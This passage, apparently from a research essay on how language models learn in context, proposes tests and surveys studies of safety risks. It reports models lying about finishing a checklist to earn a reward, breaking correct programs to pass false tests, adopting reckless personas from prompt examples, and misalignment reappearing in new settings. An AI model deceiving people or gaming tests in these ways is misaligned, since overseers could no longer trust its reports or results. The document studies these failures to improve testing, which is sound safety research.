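A level test probably would not have predicted this jump, because a model that can barely use its prompt will fail tests at most levels, whatever it is about to learn. Researchers might have had some warning if they had checked whether the earlier head had started to form. That forecast would use a known part of the mechanism, whereas forecasts from the hierarchy use only behaviour.

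### A test that could count against the hierarchy

A proper study could test levels 3 to 7, since levels 1 and 2 still lack an established test for large models and level 8 lacks a conclusive one even for animals. The test for each level would use the same newly invented words and answer format, and researchers would keep the items private to keep them out of training data. A model might pass a level by getting 80% correct. At levels 6 and 7, only its first responses to new items would count. At levels 3 to 5, its score would also have to fall when the rewards no longer depended on its choices. Each test would have a second version with a long delay, to measure memory separately.

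The strongest models would probably pass too many of the tests, so smaller open models would be more useful, especially those whose developers publish copies saved at several points in training. Researchers could test one copy at each level and then see what the next copy can do. They would need perhaps 20 or more separate training runs, since copies from the same run are not independent.

The later capabilities could be finishing the later puzzles of unpublished games without instructions and completing a long job with tools that stop working without notice. The researchers would run all the models in the same harness and report how many puzzles each model finished as well as its official score.

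Before measuring these capabilities, the researchers would publish three forecasts of which models will gain them. Forecast A would use training compute and general benchmarks. Forecast B would add to these the average score on the level tests, and forecast C would instead add the highest level a model reaches without failing a lower one. The researchers would fit the forecasts on some training runs and compare them on others, using the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 80% would get a penalty of 0.04 if the model gained the capability and 0.64 if it did not.

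| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| B and C do no better than A | The level tests add nothing to existing measures |
| B beats A, but C does no better than B | The tests are useful, but their order is not |
| C beats both A and B | The order helps to predict what models gain next |
| Models often pass level 6 or 7 while failing level 4 or 5 | The order is wrong for these models, if the tests were fair |

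Even if forecast C were the most accurate, that would not establish that the lower levels are prerequisites, because easier abilities may simply appear first. To test whether level 5 is a prerequisite, researchers could take a model that fails at level 5 and train one copy on many invented level 5 problems. A second copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated problems. Both would then continue with identical ordinary training. If level 5 is a prerequisite, the first copy should usually reach levels 6 and 7 sooner. If, across repeated runs, the first copy passed level 5 early but reached the higher levels no sooner than the second, that would count against the hierarchy.

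## Which safety risks depend on how models learn in context?

Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it, but the model keeps learning from its prompts after release. It may learn to exploit a faulty reward, pick up bad behaviour from examples, continue that behaviour after a correction, or return to it in a different setting. How the model learned the behaviour affects how likely the problem is and what would fix it.

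### Exploiting a flawed reward

Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in a reward to earn it without doing what people wanted. It usually happens in training, but it can also happen within a prompt, as a model revises its work in response to feedback. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues traced this to feedback loops, and their definition of hacking included harmful side effects. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model wrote an essay and the same model scored it under a different prompt. The paper defined hacking more narrowly, as a divergence between these scores and human ratings.

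*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would lie to earn a reward. A user asked the model to confirm that a checklist for an expensive experiment was complete, but the model had not finished its own items. It earned a reward only if it claimed that everything was done. After each low reward, the prompt asked it to reflect and try again. On the harder version of the task, GPT-4o mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of runs with repeated attempts. Other models cheated in up to 97% of runs, and more capable models generally needed fewer attempts before they cheated.

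The models can't have copied the cheat from an earlier attempt, because each run ended as soon as an attempt succeeded. It is less clear that they learned it from the reward, because the request to reflect also implied that the honest answer was wrong. The researchers compared these runs only with single attempts. Testing whether the reward mattered would require a control with the same retries and reflection but with random rewards or none.

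Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the feedback in *COBALT*. They swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both made correct programs incorrect to fit the false tests. Claude's accuracy kept falling from turn to turn with the false tests, whereas it kept rising with the true ones.

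The content of the feedback clearly mattered here, while Kwon's false scores made little difference. This may be because a failed test, unlike a score, shows the model a specific output to aim for. But a model that follows a false test may be trusting the test rather than hacking. The most common error in most models was to reinterpret the problem so that the tests made sense, as a programmer who trusted the tests might do. A useful control would be to warn the model that some tests may be wrong. A model that had trusted the tests should then defend its correct program more often, while one that was trying to pass them whether or not they were right should not.

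Training can change how a model uses such feedback. Reinforcement learning on programming problems raised the number of hacking errors in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855. Adding false tests to the training, while still rewarding programs that were actually correct, cut the number to 85.

Reward hacking also seems to be common when agents improve code over many rounds. In a study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found that 74% of optimisations on one benchmark and 47% on another improved the proxy score without improving the real result. These figures don't establish the cause, because an agent could produce such optimisations either by learning from the score or by copying an early program that happened to score well.

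### Bad conduct from a few examples

In emergent misalignment, a model that has learned one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave elsewhere. For example, models trained to write insecure code have praised Nazis and given dangerous medical advice. In 2025 Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights. They explained this effect as a conflict between safety and following the context.

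Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested which part of the prompt matters. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked 64 other questions, such as what it would wish for. The advice stayed the same, but its presentation changed:

| Presentation of the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as negative examples | 0% |
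| A log of an assistant's earlier answers | 4% |
| Questions and answers, with the next answer left open | 38% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same style | 52% |
| The documents, with a request to continue in the same style | 68% |

Across ten sets of examples, the open question-and-answer format produced misaligned answers 31% of the time and the documents produced them 0.6% of the time, so the effect did not depend on one set. The effect was almost as strong on the 35 questions that had nothing to do with money or risk.

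Task recognition explains this better than task learning. Eight examples are too few to teach a model a new character, but they may be enough for it to recognize a reckless adviser it knows from training. In one experiment, a description of a misaligned character, with no examples, produced misaligned answers 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that obedience could explain the last two rows of the table, but the open question-and-answer format contained no request to continue.

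The risk varies greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed a weaker effect, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, as refusals increased. Attackers also fill long prompts with harmful examples, but usually to get an answer to a harmful request.

A control for contingency would show whether a model can learn when to behave badly. One prompt would contain reckless answers about money and careful answers about cooking. A matched prompt would contain the same number of reckless answers, spread at random over both topics. A model that learned the contingency would be reckless only about money after the first prompt and about both topics after the second.

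### Persistence after a correction

When a user corrects a model, the original mistake usually stays in the prompt, where the model can still attend to it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models reasoning problems with a wrong solution included and asked them to check that solution first. The wrong solution typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% on one set of competition problems. Stronger models were less affected. Across four problem sets, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points, and it gained slightly on one.

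The effect persisted even when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In the Game of 24, where solution structures can be compared exactly, the models' new answers still resembled the wrong one more than answers written from scratch did. Prompt length can't be the main cause, since correct solutions in the prompt generally improved performance.

This is direct evidence that errors persist, and some of the models are in commercial use. But the errors were in reasoning problems, not in conduct, and they came from solutions that were often written by other models. In the reversal experiments, DeepSeek-V3.2 kept choosing the previously better planet long after the odds had changed, which is direct evidence about arbitrary choices. The persistence of animals after a reversal is only an analogy, useful for deciding what to test but not for estimating how often a deployed assistant will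 repeat misconduct.

A direct test could use a conversation in which an assistant shares a customer's private details, the user corrects it, and many turns later it has another opportunity to share such details. A matched prompt would include the correction as a general rule but leave out the incident. If the assistant shared private details equally often in both cases, the cause would be an existing habit rather than a lasting effect of the incident.

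### Return in another setting

The closest parallel in large models to renewal, the return of a lost response when the setting changes, comes from an experiment on in-weights learning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. But when it was prompted to answer in the form of a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for GPT-4o without the extra training.

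The order of events matches renewal, but the effect is small. The effect was larger when the insecure code and the good conversations were mixed in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code, the request for a Python string led to misaligned answers 22% of the time. The model may have learned to behave badly in one setting and well in another. This larger effect is not renewal, because the model had not first learned the bad behaviour and then lost it.

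Dubiński and colleagues made these models for their experiments, so the results do not show how often suppressed behaviour returns in products. Renewal within a prompt has so far appeared only in Qiao's small networks. Animal research also suggests, though only by analogy, that a correction may be tied to the setting where it was made.

A behaviour can also return because the harness dropped the correction. *AMBER* (2026) examined web agents that rewrite their memory at every step. After four steps, the memory still contained feedback about an error in only 4.5% of runs. An experimenter could separate forgetting from renewal by first changing only the setting, with the correction still in the prompt, and then deleting only the correction, with the setting unchanged.

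### How the cause affects the remedy

If a flawed reward causes the behaviour, the best remedy is to correct the reward or the instructions. Deleting old attempts would not help for long, since the model could learn the same behaviour again. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flawed instructions in 50 to 70% of cases, and having them rewrite the instructions typically reduced the flaw by over 90%. But developers may not want a model to rewrite its own instructions without review, because it could also weaken a needed rule.

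If the model is imitating earlier attempts, removing the bad ones should help more than marking them as failures. Kwon and colleagues found that marking failed programs with a score of zero barely reduced repetition. Replacing the programs with written summaries of what had gone wrong, which left the model no program to copy, lowered repetition to about 12%, less than the 16% expected without any memory.

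Cleaning up the prompt also helped in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. On a set of science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47% without a wrong solution in its prompt and 17% with one. When it first filtered the solution to keep only the useful steps, it scored 44%. Filtering worked less well on some tasks.

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what agents should store over a long series of tasks. An agent that answered questions about hospital records was right 39% of the time when it stored only its correct work, and 13% when it stored everything. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o mini, and the researchers already knew the right answers. In a driving task, letting a model choose what to store produced worse results than adding nothing to memory. These experiments support removing incorrect work but did not compare that with marking it.

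Removing the record of a failed action also removes the warning against repeating it. In *AMBER*, the agent that kept its old notes repeated a rejected action 1.29 times on average, compared with 1.95 times for an agent that overwrote them. The two agents may have differed in other ways, but the result makes sense if the action came from the model's own habits, because deleting the record leaves those habits in place. In that case, a short note that the action failed would be better than either the full record or no record.

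Deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not be enough either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that the agent's records still contain the actions it took under the rule, so it may infer the same rule from them again. They found associations between old and new rules that are consistent with this. Their alternative keeps the records but writes new advice for each task and discards it afterwards. It had the highest task success rate in seven of nine comparisons, but the comparisons did not measure safety.

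Marking examples as bad or untrusted does seem to work when they suggest a role for the model to adopt. Labelling the reckless advice as negative examples eliminated its effect on Gemini. A system message instructing Gemini to treat such text as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to none, even when the text included an instruction to continue in the same style. One possible reason these results differ from Kwon's is that Gemini had to answer new questions, so the prompt contained no answer to copy.

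If a correction is tied to the setting where it was given, a model that behaves well there may still return to the old behaviour in the setting where it learned that behaviour. Developers should then repeat the correction in the original setting and test the model there.

### Level tests or direct tests?

Direct tests measure a dangerous ability or behaviour itself, for example by asking a model to break into a practice computer system. They do not rely on a theory of learning, so a mistaken theory cannot invalidate them. Level tests have not yet predicted any dangerous ability, and the available results did not predict the jump on ARC-AGI-3.

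A low score on a level test would also be poor evidence of safety, because a model may have learned how to break into computers from its training text and not need to learn anything from the prompt. A high score would not show that a model is dangerous either. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had perfect scores on relational matching, but Gemini 3.1 Pro picked up bad conduct from examples and the later GPT-5.5 did not.

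Level tests could give an earlier warning than direct tests, because they use harmless material that even a weak model can attempt. They could also explain a failure. A direct test might show only that an agent cheats, but swapping the rewards on its earlier attempts would help show whether to fix the reward or clean up the memory.

Direct tests can also miss a danger if they leave out the conditions for learning. GPT-4o mini would have appeared never to cheat on the checklist in ten thousand single attempts, and the models trained on insecure code looked safe when asked ordinary questions. Research on learning could therefore improve direct tests even if the levels turn out not to be ordered. Based on that research, testers could give the model repeated attempts with feedback, put examples of bad conduct in its prompt, and return it to the original setting after a correction.
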